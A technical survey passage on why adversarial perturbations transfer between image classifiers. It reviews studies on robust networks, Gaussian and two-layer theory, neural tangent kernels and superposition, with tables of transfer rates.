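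Robust networks become alike only in some respects. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested an earlier claim that robust networks for one task are nearly interchangeable. On images built to contain only the features one network uses, robust networks agreed with each other more than standard networks did. On ordinary images, their predictions agreed less as robustness increased. Their hidden activations became more similar on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet only one of four measures showed a significant increase.

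Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the output layer. When they trained new output layers on the hidden values of robust ImageNet networks, the predictions agreed more. This matters for gradient alignment. If h(x) is the vector of hidden values and J its matrix of derivatives with respect to the picture, the gradient of the preference for class t over class y is

Jᵀ(w_t − w_y),

where w_t and w_y are the output weights for the two classes. Two networks with the same features can therefore still have different gradients if they weigh the features differently. Shared robust features make alignment likely but do not guarantee it.

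The third possible explanation is smoothness. If a source's gradient changes quickly from point to point, PGD fits part of its perturbation to local details that other networks lack. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* derives a lower bound on transfer that increases with the source's smoothness and the similarity of the gradients. Smoothness could also raise the measured cosine by removing local fluctuations that differ between networks.

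But smoothness alone would make robust sources better against every target. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, robust sources did much worse against the ordinary ResNet-50. In tests by Springer and colleagues, success against ordinary targets fell once the source became too robust. Both results fit better with the idea that attacks transfer when the source and target rely on features of similar fragility.

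The best explanation therefore seems to be that adversarial training filters the features networks use and leaves ones they share. Smoothness probably adds to the effect for slightly robust sources. Researchers could measure its contribution by averaging an ordinary network's gradient over many small random changes to the picture. If the averaged gradients of ordinary networks aligned as well as those of robust ones, the common direction would have existed before adversarial training. To isolate the effect of the constraint that adversarial training imposes, researchers could adversarially train two networks on the same pictures with labels that depend on different visible content. Alignment along directions that predict neither set of labels would count against the shared-feature explanation.

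### Why ordinary networks can have near-zero similarity and still share attacks

Adversarial examples are well known to transfer between ordinary networks, even though the similarity between these networks is near zero. Perturbation size, the attack and the pair of networks explain much of this apparent conflict. All the networks in this table had ordinary training on ImageNet.

| Source and target | Attack | Limit | Success |
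|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to three other designs (Wang and colleagues) | PGD, untargeted | 4/255 | 2.8% |
| Same | PGD, untargeted | 16/255 | 6.2% |
| Same | OPS, untargeted | 4/255 | 14.3% |
| Same | OPS, untargeted | 16/255 | 71.9% |
| Same | PGD, targeted | 16/255 | 0% |
| WideResNet-50-2 to ResNet-50 (Djilani and colleagues) | LGV, untargeted | 4/255 | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet121 (Springer and colleagues) | 300 steps, targeted | 16/255 | 77.9% |

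LGV trains the source model further and then attacks the resulting variants. The high rates come from attacks designed to transfer, and the two highest are for pairs of convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues found both near-zero similarity and weak transfer in their tests, which used plain PGD and mostly unrelated model designs.

A weakly aligned perturbation can still transfer if it is large enough. Suppose a direct attack needs to change each pixel value by 0.25/255 to fool a network, and a perturbation of the same size from another network has 4% of the effect. To first order, the transferred attack then needs a change of (0.25/0.04)/255 = 6.25/255, so it fails at 4/255 and succeeds at 16/255. The cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 that Liu and colleagues measured may therefore explain more of the transfer they saw than a single step suggests, although the linear estimate becomes unreliable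 over such distances.

The sensitivity map also gives every pixel value above the threshold the same weight, so a low similarity between two maps doesn't prove that the gradients are unrelated. Suppose a tenth of the values have gradients ten times as large as the rest, and two networks agree on the signs of all the large gradients but only half of the others. The cosine between the maps is 0.1, while the cosine between the gradients is 0.92. This is an extreme case, and the small cosines in Liu and colleagues' experiment suggest that real ImageNet gradients are far from it.

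Both measures describe only the unmodified picture. Perturbations of size 16/255 from the robust Swin-B fooled the four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time, even though its map had almost nothing in common with theirs. Perturbations this large can weaken broad, visible patterns that ordinary networks also use. Near the original picture, finer details dominate the ordinary networks' gradients and hide this shared dependence.

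## What can be proved in simple models

The data, the architecture and the starting weights together shape a deep network's input gradient, and experiments can only vary them one at a time. In simple enough models, one can calculate the gradient and trace each part of it to its cause.

### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a model with two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean ym and covariance matrix S. The best classifier compares the two densities at an input x, and the logarithm of their ratio is

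log p(x | 1) − log p(x | −1) = 2 xᵀS⁻¹m.

The classifier therefore outputs the sign of xᵀS⁻¹m, and its gradient has the direction S⁻¹m at every input. If the coordinates vary independently, each coordinate's weight is its mean divided by its variance.

Suppose that in class 1 the first coordinate has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The weights are 1/1² = 1 and 0.1/0.05² = 40, so the direction is (1, 40). The score x₁ + 40x₂ has mean 5 and standard deviation √5, and the classifier is right about 98.7% of the time. The first coordinate alone would give 84.1% and the second alone 97.7%. If an attacker lowers the second coordinate of class 1 inputs by 0.2, their mean score falls from 5 to −3 and accuracy on them falls to about 9%.

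The second coordinate is a useful, non-robust feature in the formal sense. Scaled to variance one, it has a correlation of 0.89 with the label, and the attacker's change of 0.2 turns this into −0.89. The same change to the first coordinate lowers its correlation only from 0.71 to 0.57.

Two models fitted to large disjoint samples both learn a direction close to (1, 40), because the distribution alone determines it. With only 100 examples each, one model might estimate the ratio of the weights as 31 and the other as 49, but the cosine between their gradients would still be above 0.999. The models don't need to have any training examples or starting weights in common, and the direction they share predicts the label, as in the shared-feature account.

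The sample size needed depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose S is the identity matrix and each model estimates only m, from n examples in d dimensions. Sampling error adds about d/n to the squared length of each estimate, so the cosine between two independent estimates is roughly ‖m‖²/(‖m‖² + d/n). With ‖m‖² = 5, which again gives 98.7% accuracy, and d = 3,072, the cosine is 0.94 for samples of 10,000 and 0.62 for samples of 1,000. Small samples can therefore weaken alignment even when the useful features are the same. This may partly explain why attacks on the lymph-node networks trained on a tenth of the data transferred so poorly.

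### The attacker's distance and the data's distance

Ilyas and colleagues trace vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The attacker has to keep the perturbation's Euclidean length small, but the classifier responds to the Mahalanobis distance, √((x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m)), which is measured in standard deviations. A step of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation along the first coordinate and four standard deviations along the second.

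Their theorem concerns an attacker who makes an input as improbable as possible under its own class, but pays a penalty for the length of the perturbation. The penalty has a weight C greater than one over the smallest variance. Up to a constant factor, the attack raises the loss by

tr[(I + (CS − I)⁻¹)²] − d.

A direction with variance v contributes (Cv/(Cv − 1))² − 1 to this sum, which grows without limit as Cv approaches 1. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, which makes the two distances proportional. With C = 500, the sum is 24.0 for the variances in the example (1 and 0.0025), but would be 0.016 for two equal variances with the same total.

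The mean m does not appear in this formula. If the second coordinate had mean zero in both classes, the attack would raise the loss just as much, but the classifier would give that coordinate no weight and make no extra mistakes. So the theorem relates vulnerability to directions in which the data vary little, whether or not they are useful. The link to useful features comes from the classifier's direction, S⁻¹m, which depends on m.

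A second theorem describes adversarial training in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, for small perturbation limits. The model still learns the true mean, but it replaces S with

S/2 + I/λ + √(S/λ + S²/4),

where 1/λ tends to grow with the perturbation limit. If 1/λ is 0.1, the variances in the example become 1.19 and 0.117, and the direction changes from (1, 40) to about (1, 1). Accuracy falls to 86%, but an attack of length 0.2 can't push it below 79%. Two models trained this way on large samples would still align, now mostly along a robust direction. This supports the view of adversarial training as a filter on the features a network uses.

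Ilyas and colleagues also describe a two-dimensional dataset for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet training with any standard loss function produces an accurate but brittle one. Two models trained on this dataset would share that brittleness because of their common loss as well as the data.

The Gaussian model has no hidden layers, but *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a similar result for a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent on structured data. Standard training mainly learns the non-robust feature, and adversarial perturbations point against it. Adversarial training strengthens the robust feature and suppresses the non-robust one. This result also supports the shared-feature account, though the proof assumes that the data contain such features.

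### Directions the data never use

If we add a third coordinate that is zero in every input, like x₃ in the example with cats and dogs, the formula S⁻¹m no longer gives an answer, because the coordinate's mean and variance are both zero. Gradient descent still gives one, because it leaves w₃ at its starting value. For a linear score w · x, the derivative of the loss with respect to w₃ is proportional to x₃, which is always zero.

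Suppose training has brought the first two weights of both models to (1, 40). The gradients are identical if w₃ started at 30 in both models, but their cosine is only 0.28 if it started at 30 in one and −30 in the other. With independent starting values that average zero, the third coordinate adds nothing to the expected dot product but lengthens both gradients, which tends to reduce the cosine.

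*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proved that the same thing happens in a network with a hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the input and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. The training data lie in a linear subspace that leaves ℓ of the d dimensions unused. Every training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace never changes.

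These leftover weights make the trained network sensitive to changes that no real input contains. If k of the h hidden units respond to an input, the gradient in the unused directions has, with high probability, a length of at least

√(kℓ/(2hd)).

With half the units active and half the dimensions unused, this is 0.35. Typical inputs in this setting have length about √d, or 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, so a comparatively small step can change the output considerably.

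Melamed and colleagues also used the leftover weights alone to construct a single direction that can change the network's answer on any input in the subspace. Only the length and sign of the step depend on the input. The proof requires ℓ, the number of unused dimensions, to be at least 32(h − 1)log(h²d). With 3,072 dimensions, the network can therefore have at most eight hidden units, even if nearly all the dimensions are unused. They regard this requirement as a limitation of their proof technique.

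They studied one network at a time, but their setting also determines how the gradients of two networks compare outside the data subspace. On inputs in the subspace, the weight components outside it affect neither the outputs nor the training, so they are independent of everything the network learns. If two networks have independent starting weights, the expected dot product of their gradients outside the subspace is zero. If they share starting weights, those gradients align more when more of the same hidden units are active in both. For example, if half the units are active in each network and a quarter are active in both, the cosine between the gradients is about 0.5.

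This is a proven case of World 1, since the brittle directions predict nothing. But it supports the geometric account only for networks that start from the same weights. Networks initialised independently each develop their own vulnerabilities, like those Nakkiran's attack finds.

The argument fails when an architecture ties weights together, as in the earlier linear model that can use only the sum of a centre value and a corner value. Even if the corner were zero in every picture, independently initialised models would still have aligned weights on the corner. Convolutional networks also tie weights, so the geometric account remains possible for them.

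Real pictures also don't lie exactly in a subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions contain 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 contain the remaining 5%, and some of that may predict the label. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) argues that the best classifier has to use low-variance directions when the classes overlap along the high-variance ones. For example, wing size does not fully separate birds from insects, because some insects have larger wings than a hummingbird, but the presence of a beak helps tell them apart. The classes in the Gaussian example also overlap, since the first coordinate alone gives only 84.1% accuracy. Sensitivity to a low-variance direction could therefore come from a learned feature or be left over from the start of training.

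Regularisation with a penalty on the squared length of the weights shrinks the leftover part by a constant factor at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, both common choices, about 5% of it remains after 60,000 steps. Smaller starting weights also reduce the leftover part. When Melamed and colleagues used them in a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, the network became harder to fool, but attacks confined to the data's subspace worked almost as well as before.

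Adversarial training may more directly remove the leftover random sensitivities that differ between networks. According to *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), the perturbations needed to fool a classifier outside the data's subspace can become arbitrarily small, under an L∞ bound, as the number of unused dimensions grows. But perturbed training images fill all the dimensions, leaving none unused. If so, adversarial training would raise alignment partly by removing these sensitivities.

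### Learning the true classes from wrong labels

The relabelling experiment has a theory of its own. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, considered a network with one hidden layer, two classes and training inputs that are nearly at right angles to one another. The hidden units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. An earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues implies that, after unlimited training, the network classifies an input z by the sign of s · z, where

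s = Σ λₙyₙxₙ

is a sum over the training inputs with positive weights λₙ. The best attack towards a class tₙ therefore adds εtₙs/‖s‖ to xₙ. Each perturbation is, up to its sign, the same weighted sum of all the training inputs.

A second network then trains on the perturbed inputs with the labels tₙ. If these inputs are also nearly at right angles, the theorem applies again with new positive weights cₙ, and the second network classifies z by the sign of

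Σ cₙtₙ(xₙ + εtₙs/‖s‖) · z = Σ cₙtₙ xₙ · z + ε(Σ cₙ) s · z/‖s‖.

The labels disappear from the last term because tₙ² = 1. Every training example pushes this term towards the first network's answer, while random labels make the contributions to the other term partly cancel. When the number of training examples N is large, the last term is larger than the other by a factor of about √N if z slightly resembles many training inputs. The proof does not cover inputs that closely resemble a few training inputs and barely resemble the rest.

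The assumptions are far from realistic. For 50,000 inputs of equal length, they require the cosine between any two to be below 1/150,000 in absolute value. No such set exists in 3,072 dimensions, because some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.017 in absolute value.

The proof also allows only very small perturbations. When the inputs have equal length R and are exactly at right angles to one another, fooling the first network on a training input takes a perturbation longer than R/√N, but the theorem requires one shorter than about R/√(3N). If the two labels are always swapped, the perturbation must also be longer than R/√N to teach the second network the true classes. Within the theorem's range, the network instead learns the swapped classes from the visible content. Kumano and colleagues discuss swapped labels separately and add the assumption that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust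 features. Their main proof thus covers random targets, the weaker form of the experiment.

Another version of the proof adds the perturbations to random noise instead of training pictures, so that no visible content can leak into the training set. With enough dimensions and noise inputs, the second network agrees with the first on any given input with high probability. In a test with 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 noise inputs, the second network correctly classified about 99% of the first network's training data.

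However, that training data was random noise with random labels, so no feature could have predicted the labels of new inputs. The second network must therefore have recovered what the first had memorised, much as Wallace's small network did with 32 random points. The theorem proves that the two networks agree. The second learns the true classes only if the first had learned them, so the proof is as consistent with Wallace's interpretation as with the shared-feature account.

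Experiments with deeper networks agree only in part with the theory. A WideResNet trained on perturbed, relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures reached 77.1% accuracy with random targets and 42.8% with the fixed rule. When the perturbations were added to noise instead, accuracy stayed at about 10%, which is chance. On MNIST, a convolutional network trained on perturbed noise scored above chance, at 28% to 33%. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may differ too much from natural photographs for a CIFAR-10 classifier to extract features that generalise.

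### Wide networks and any data

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped the assumption about right angles and assumed a very wide hidden layer instead. In such a network, each unit's weights move so little that almost the same units respond to a given input before and after training. For a simple loss, −y f(x), and a training time T, the gradient of the trained network at x then has the direction

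(T/N) Σ yₖΦ(x, xₖ)xₖ + remainder,

where Φ is a positive number that tends to be larger for similar inputs. The sum comes from training and the remainder from the starting weights. The sum can grow with the training time and the dimension, while the remainder stays about the same size.

The rest of the proof follows the earlier pattern. The two networks give the same answer on an input if their simplified scores are both far enough from zero and have the same sign. That the signs match is an assumption about the input, which holds, for example, when the input correlates consistently with the training examples of one class.

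The two networks start from independent random weights, so this kind of learning does not depend on shared parameters, whereas subliminal learning in the MNIST experiments does. The proof holds for perturbations of any size, although its conditions are easier to meet when the perturbations are larger.

The gradient formula implies that two wide networks trained on the same data share the whole sum and differ only in the remainder. If they train on large disjoint samples instead, both sums approach the same average, E[yΦ(x, x′)x′], where x′ is a random input with label y. This average is zero when the labels are random, so it has a component along a direction only if the inputs' values along that direction, weighted by their similarity to x, correlate with the label. For wide networks without weight sharing, this is a strong argument for shared features as the explanation.

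But the features in a perturbation need not be brittle. If Φ were constant, the average in the two-Gaussian example would be m = (1, 0.1), so an attack would mainly change the robust coordinate. In the first of the two papers, Kumano and colleagues say they do not consider whether these features are robust. Because random targets allow robust features to leak into the training set, neither proof shows that a network can learn the true classes from brittle patterns alone.

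The required width is also large, growing at least with the square of the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that square is over nine million, although about 100 hidden units were enough in tests on Gaussian data. The proofs describe perturbations only as sums of raw pictures, whereas deep networks change their hidden features substantially during training and respond to complex visual patterns. The fixed-rule result of Ilyas and colleagues, with ten classes and repeated attack steps, has not been proved.

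### A direction that fools every accurate linear classifier

Both of Kumano and colleagues' proofs depend on how the networks train. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, made no such assumption. They considered all linear classifiers that separate a given training set without error. The margin of such a classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training point. Let w* be the unit weight vector of the classifier with the largest margin, γ*. A standard result gives

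w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

For any other separating classifier with unit weights w, offset b and margin γ, it follows that

w · w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ > 0.

Moving any training point far enough along w*, away from its class, therefore makes every one of these classifiers misclassify it. Applying the same formula to w* gives Σ αᵢ = 1/γ*, so the cosine between w and w* is at least γ/γ*.

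If two linear classifiers both have 90% of the largest possible margin, each one's gradient is within 26 degrees of the maximum-margin direction w*, so the cosine between their gradients is at least 0.62. There is no such guarantee for small margins. Suppose the only cat is at (1, 0) and the only dog is at (−1, 0). Classifiers with gradients (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) both label them correctly, but the cosine between their gradients is −0.98. Moving the cat far enough to the left fools both classifiers, but using one classifier's gradient to move the cat toward that classifier's "dog" side makes the other more confident that it is a cat.

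Fitting the data therefore guarantees that a common adversarial direction exists, but not that an attack on one model will find it. Training can lead the attack to that direction, because gradient descent on logistic loss tends towards the largest margin. In this model, too, the data and the inductive bias of training together produce alignment.

Charles and colleagues extended the result to classifiers trained on independent samples. Suppose each of two classifiers is trained on 10,000 points and is right and confident on at least 95% of them, and the largest weight length times the largest input length is 10. With very high probability, one direction then fools both classifiers on at least 5,786 points from each sample. If that product were 50, the bound would be negative and guarantee nothing.

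For some two-layer networks with non-negative output weights, the inputs assigned to one class form a convex region. The direction from any training example in that region towards an example of the other class is then adversarial for every such network that fits the data. However, the theorem does not limit the size of the change, and moving a picture of a dog far enough towards a picture of a cat will change any sensible classifier's answer. Even for linear classifiers, a step must be longer than γ*, the best margin available, to guarantee that at least one training point crosses the boundary. These theorems support the shared-feature account in that the common direction comes from the data and separates the classes, but the feature may be robust.

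Charles and colleagues trained 50 convolutional networks and 50 linear support vector machines, each on 10,000 randomly chosen MNIST digits. Perturbations transferred well between models of the same type. Perturbations from the networks also fooled the linear models somewhat, but those from the linear models fooled the networks only slightly more often than random noise did. An accurate linear model was evidently not enough to find the directions that the networks shared.

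### Features that depend on both data and architecture

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, studied a setting in which the architecture enters the gradient explicitly. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the network's output at x. In an infinitely wide network with suitable starting weights and a low learning rate, the kernel depends only on the architecture and stays fixed during training. After long training with squared error, the average output over starting weights is

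f(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Y,

where X contains the training pictures and Y their labels. The derivative of this expression with respect to x gives the input gradient, so an attacker who knows the architecture and the data can compute a perturbation before anyone trains the network.

Tsilivis and Kempe tested this on wide two-layer networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10's cars and aeroplanes. The networks' loss gradients aligned very strongly with the kernel's throughout training, and perturbations computed from the kernel lowered accuracy about as much as those computed from the networks themselves. This implies that the networks' gradients also align with each other. If two networks' gradients each have a cosine of 0.9 with the kernel's gradient and their remaining components are orthogonal, the cosine between them is 0.81.

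This formula includes the factors behind both accounts. Reversing the labels reverses the gradient, and changing the architecture changes Θ. Because the formula multiplies the data and the kernel together, we cannot in general divide the alignment into a share due to the data and a share due to the architecture.

The kernel also gives a precise definition of a network's features. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the eigenvectors of the matrix Θ(X, X), with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The prediction is then the sum of the functions

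fᵢ(x) = Θ(x, X)vᵢ (vᵢ · Y)/λᵢ.

The kernel and the images determine the pattern vᵢ, and vᵢ · Y measures the strength and sign of its alignment with the labels. Training fits the patterns with large eigenvalues first.

Tsilivis and Kempe treated each fᵢ as a classifier and measured its accuracy on new pictures, with and without a single-step attack. The fᵢ with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many others predicted the class well but failed under attack, and their gradients looked random to a person. This is direct evidence, obtained without relabelling any data, that the prediction contains useful, non-robust features.

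The first five features looked very similar across seven architectures. The fourth seemed to represent the picture's dominant colour, and the fifth horizontal edges. However, features this high in the list tend to be robust, so the comparison doesn't show whether different architectures also share the brittle features further down, which matter most for small perturbations.

The neural tangent kernel may explain why adversarially trained networks align across architectures. Tsilivis and Kempe found that, in a finite convolutional network, adversarial training concentrated the kernel more heavily on its 20 largest eigenvalues than standard training did. If different architectures mainly share the features with large eigenvalues, this concentration would make their gradients more alike. The kernel also changed considerably during both kinds of training, so in practical networks it depends on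 the data as well as the architecture, whereas at infinite width it depends only on the architecture.

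## Toy networks in which data correlations set the geometry

In a narrow network, which must fit many features into few dimensions, the data can influence how the features are arranged. Networks trained separately on the same data could therefore share a geometry. If that geometry determines which perturbations fool a network, they could also share adversarial directions.

### Superposition and interference

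A layer with two hidden units has room for only two features at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct the list. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more features than they had hidden dimensions, which is called superposition. With five features and two dimensions, for example, the feature directions formed a pentagon.

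The network reads a feature by projecting its hidden values onto that feature's direction. In a regular pentagon, the cosine is 0.31 between neighbouring directions and −0.81 between the others, so a feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours and subtracts 0.81 from the other two. These side effects, called interference, do little harm on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once and the output layer can filter out small errors.

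An attacker can make the side effects add up. If the directions are numbered in order around the pentagon, the reading of feature 1 is

x₁ + 0.31x₂ − 0.81x₃ − 0.81x₄ + 0.31x₅.

Changing each value by 0.1 can move this reading by 0.32, compared with 0.1 without interference. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to small perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed. They note that more data might not help, because superposition is the best solution when features are sparse.

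A second network could store the same features in a pentagon, but in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Its reading of feature 1 would be x₁ − 0.81x₂ + 0.31x₃ + 0.31x₄ − 0.81x₅, and the cosine between the two networks' gradients for this reading would be zero. If the order were the same, the cosine would be 1, even if one pentagon were rotated relative to the other. Whether an attack transfers therefore depends on what determines the order of the features.

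Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features influence how toy networks arrange them. The networks placed features that occur together at right angles where there was room, and side by side where there wasn't. They gave opposite directions to features that never occur together. The researchers suggested that if such correlations largely determine the arrangement, superposition could "arguably" predict that adversarial examples transfer between networks. They were hesitant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability to these examples superposition explains.

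### Attacks on a network with a bottleneck

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on an artificial task with k classes. Each input is a list of values between 0 and 1, most of them zero. The values are divided equally among the classes, and the correct answer is the class whose values have the largest sum. The network first compresses the input x into m hidden values, h = Wₑx, then computes a score for each class, z = W_d h. Because m is smaller than k, the class directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, but the networks were still more than 95% accurate.

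The researchers can recompute the correct answer after any perturbation, so they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

Let w_s and w_t be the rows of W_d for the correct class s and a wrong class t. A perturbation δ changes the score difference z_t − z_s by (w_t − w_s)ᵀWₑδ. For a given Euclidean length, the most effective perturbation therefore has the direction

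Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

If vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores input i, the attack changes that input in proportion to vᵢ · (w_t − w_s). So it also changes the inputs of an unrelated class, unless that class's direction is perpendicular to w_t − w_s.

PGD perturbations had an average cosine with this direction of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a cosine of about zero. The close match is expected, because in a linear network the formula is the input gradient of z_t − z_s, and PGD follows gradients.

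Experiments that reduce or remove superposition are more informative. When m equalled k, the network stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When the network had fewer dimensions than classes, accuracy under attack fell steeply. The table gives this accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.2.

| Hidden dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
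|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The researchers also forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts.

They also proved that two networks share their attack directions if their representations differ only by a rotation. Suppose the second network has Wₑ′ = QWₑ and w_c′ = Qw_c for every class c, where QᵀQ = I. Then

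Wₑ′ᵀ(w_t′ − w_s′) = WₑᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The proof requires the same rotation in both layers, which makes the two networks compute the same function, so every attack must transfer. The proof is still useful because it shows that the dot products between the stored directions have to match, but the directions themselves do not.

### Changing only the correlations

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the task to find out what makes these dot products match. In the uncorrelated version, each input value is active independently of the others. In the paired version, classes come in pairs whose inputs become active together. In the global version, the classes form a circle. Each example has a randomly chosen point on the circle, and classes near that point are more likely to be active.

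They trained ten networks on each version, varying only the random seed, and compared all 45 pairs within that version. To measure the similarity of two networks, they computed the cosines between class directions in each network and then correlated the two sets of cosines. The ranges in the table cover three network sizes.

| Correlations in the inputs | Similarity of the arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
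|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 to 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.25 to 0.47 | 33% |
| Global | 0.80 to 0.92 | 98% |

The 45 pairs come from only ten networks, so the pairs are not independent and the reported tests overstate the significance. But the difference between 5% and 98% is too large for this to matter.

Attacks don't transfer between networks trained on uncorrelated inputs, which suggests that a common architecture and training procedure aren't enough to cause transfer in this setting. Nothing in a fully connected network or its random starting weights distinguishes class 3 from class 5, so without correlations every order of the classes is equally likely, and the effects of interference cancel out when averaged over seeds. Correlations break this symmetry between classes in the same way for every network.

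The same symmetry limits how far the result applies to image classifiers. A convolutional network treats its inputs differently according to their position, so its architecture could favour some arrangements before training begins. Untrained networks have preferred directions, which suggests that this happens. The bottleneck task excludes this possibility by design, so it shows that data correlations can align networks but doesn't test whether architecture can too.

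The networks' gradients are related despite the 5% transfer rate, because attacks on every network raise the inputs of class t and lower those of class s. If seven class directions are evenly spaced around a circle, in an order that varies randomly between seeds, the expected cosine between two networks' gradients is about 0.30. This alignment comes entirely from the true evidence for the two classes. It contributes little to transfer because a successful attack must leave the correct answer unchanged, so interference has to produce much of the change in the network's output.

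### Correlated inputs without brittle features

Results from autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input, help explain why global correlations have such a strong effect. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 features whose correlations form a circle (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, 2026). With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the networks arranged the features in the same circle. With six to ten, they placed the features in opposite pairs, and with 12 they stored each one separately, so the circle disappeared. Correlations therefore shape the geometry most directly when the network has few hidden dimensions.

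In the circular arrangement, interference can be useful. When the autoencoders learned which words occur together in Wikipedia text, "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Stevinson and colleagues had also proposed that the data determine how networks arrange features, but in their account, features that are active together are arranged to interfere as little as possible.

The difference affects whether the shared directions predict the label. Suppose the bottleneck network places classes next to each other when they are often active together. Activity in one class then raises its neighbour's score, and in the data it also makes the neighbour a more likely answer than a class on the far side of the circle. The shared direction is therefore predictive, although the information is redundant because the class sums already determine the answer.

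Neither result depends on brittle features in the inputs. A network with one hidden dimension per class solves the same kind of task, and no attack on it succeeded. The vulnerability comes from compression, and the correlations determine which form it takes. The shared-feature account therefore doesn't describe these cases. An account based on architecture alone doesn't either, because changing the data changes the geometry.

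### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same structure in vision transformers. They inserted a layer of m values before the class scores and compared two profiles of each successful attack from class s to class t. The latent profile depends only on the last layer's weights. Its entry for each class c is w_c · (w_t − w_s), where w_c is the weight vector for class c. The input profile measures how far the perturbation moves the image along the input gradient of each class's score. They excluded classes s and t because including them would have made the two profiles agree automatically.

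| CIFAR-10 transformers | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the profiles | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Consistency of interference across seeds | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy on unmodified pictures | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |

The tightest bottleneck greatly reduced accuracy, but this doesn't explain the trend in the first row. ResNet-50s stayed between 94.5% and 97.2% accurate at all four widths while their correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33. The trend also appeared in transformers without a bottleneck. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions their representations effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

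Some of this agreement follows from the narrowness of the layer. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the hidden values with respect to the picture. For a small step along the gradient, the input profile has the entries

w_c · JJᵀ(w_t − w_s),

which differ from the latent profile only by the factor JJᵀ. With two hidden values, this factor can turn w_t − w_s by less than 90 degrees within a plane, so the profiles will often agree whatever the arrangement of the classes. With ten, the average size of the cosine between class directions was 0.12, close to the 1/9 for ten equally separated directions. In that arrangement, the latent profile is zero for every class other than s and t, so there is almost nothing to correlate.

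The consistency across seeds is more relevant to why networks align. At each width, the cosines between class directions were similar in all five networks, and similar classes, such as cats and dogs, had closer directions. Stevinson and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the same classes are hard for each network to tell apart. In support of this, the order of the classes varied randomly across seeds when the networks started from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, which classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. But each comparison was between networks with the same architecture, so it doesn't show that a different architecture would learn the same arrangement.

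None of these experiments tests transfer between image classifiers. Matching last layers wouldn't guarantee transfer either, because the input gradient of z_t − z_s is Jᵀ(w_t − w_s), and the Jacobian J depends on all the earlier layers. Interference from other classes in the last layer also can't explain transfer between two-class models, such as the linear and quadratic models Tramèr and colleagues trained to distinguish 3s from 7s. A direct test would be to fix the last layer before training, with the same class arrangement for both networks in some pairs and shuffled arrangements in others, and then compare the input gradients within each pair.

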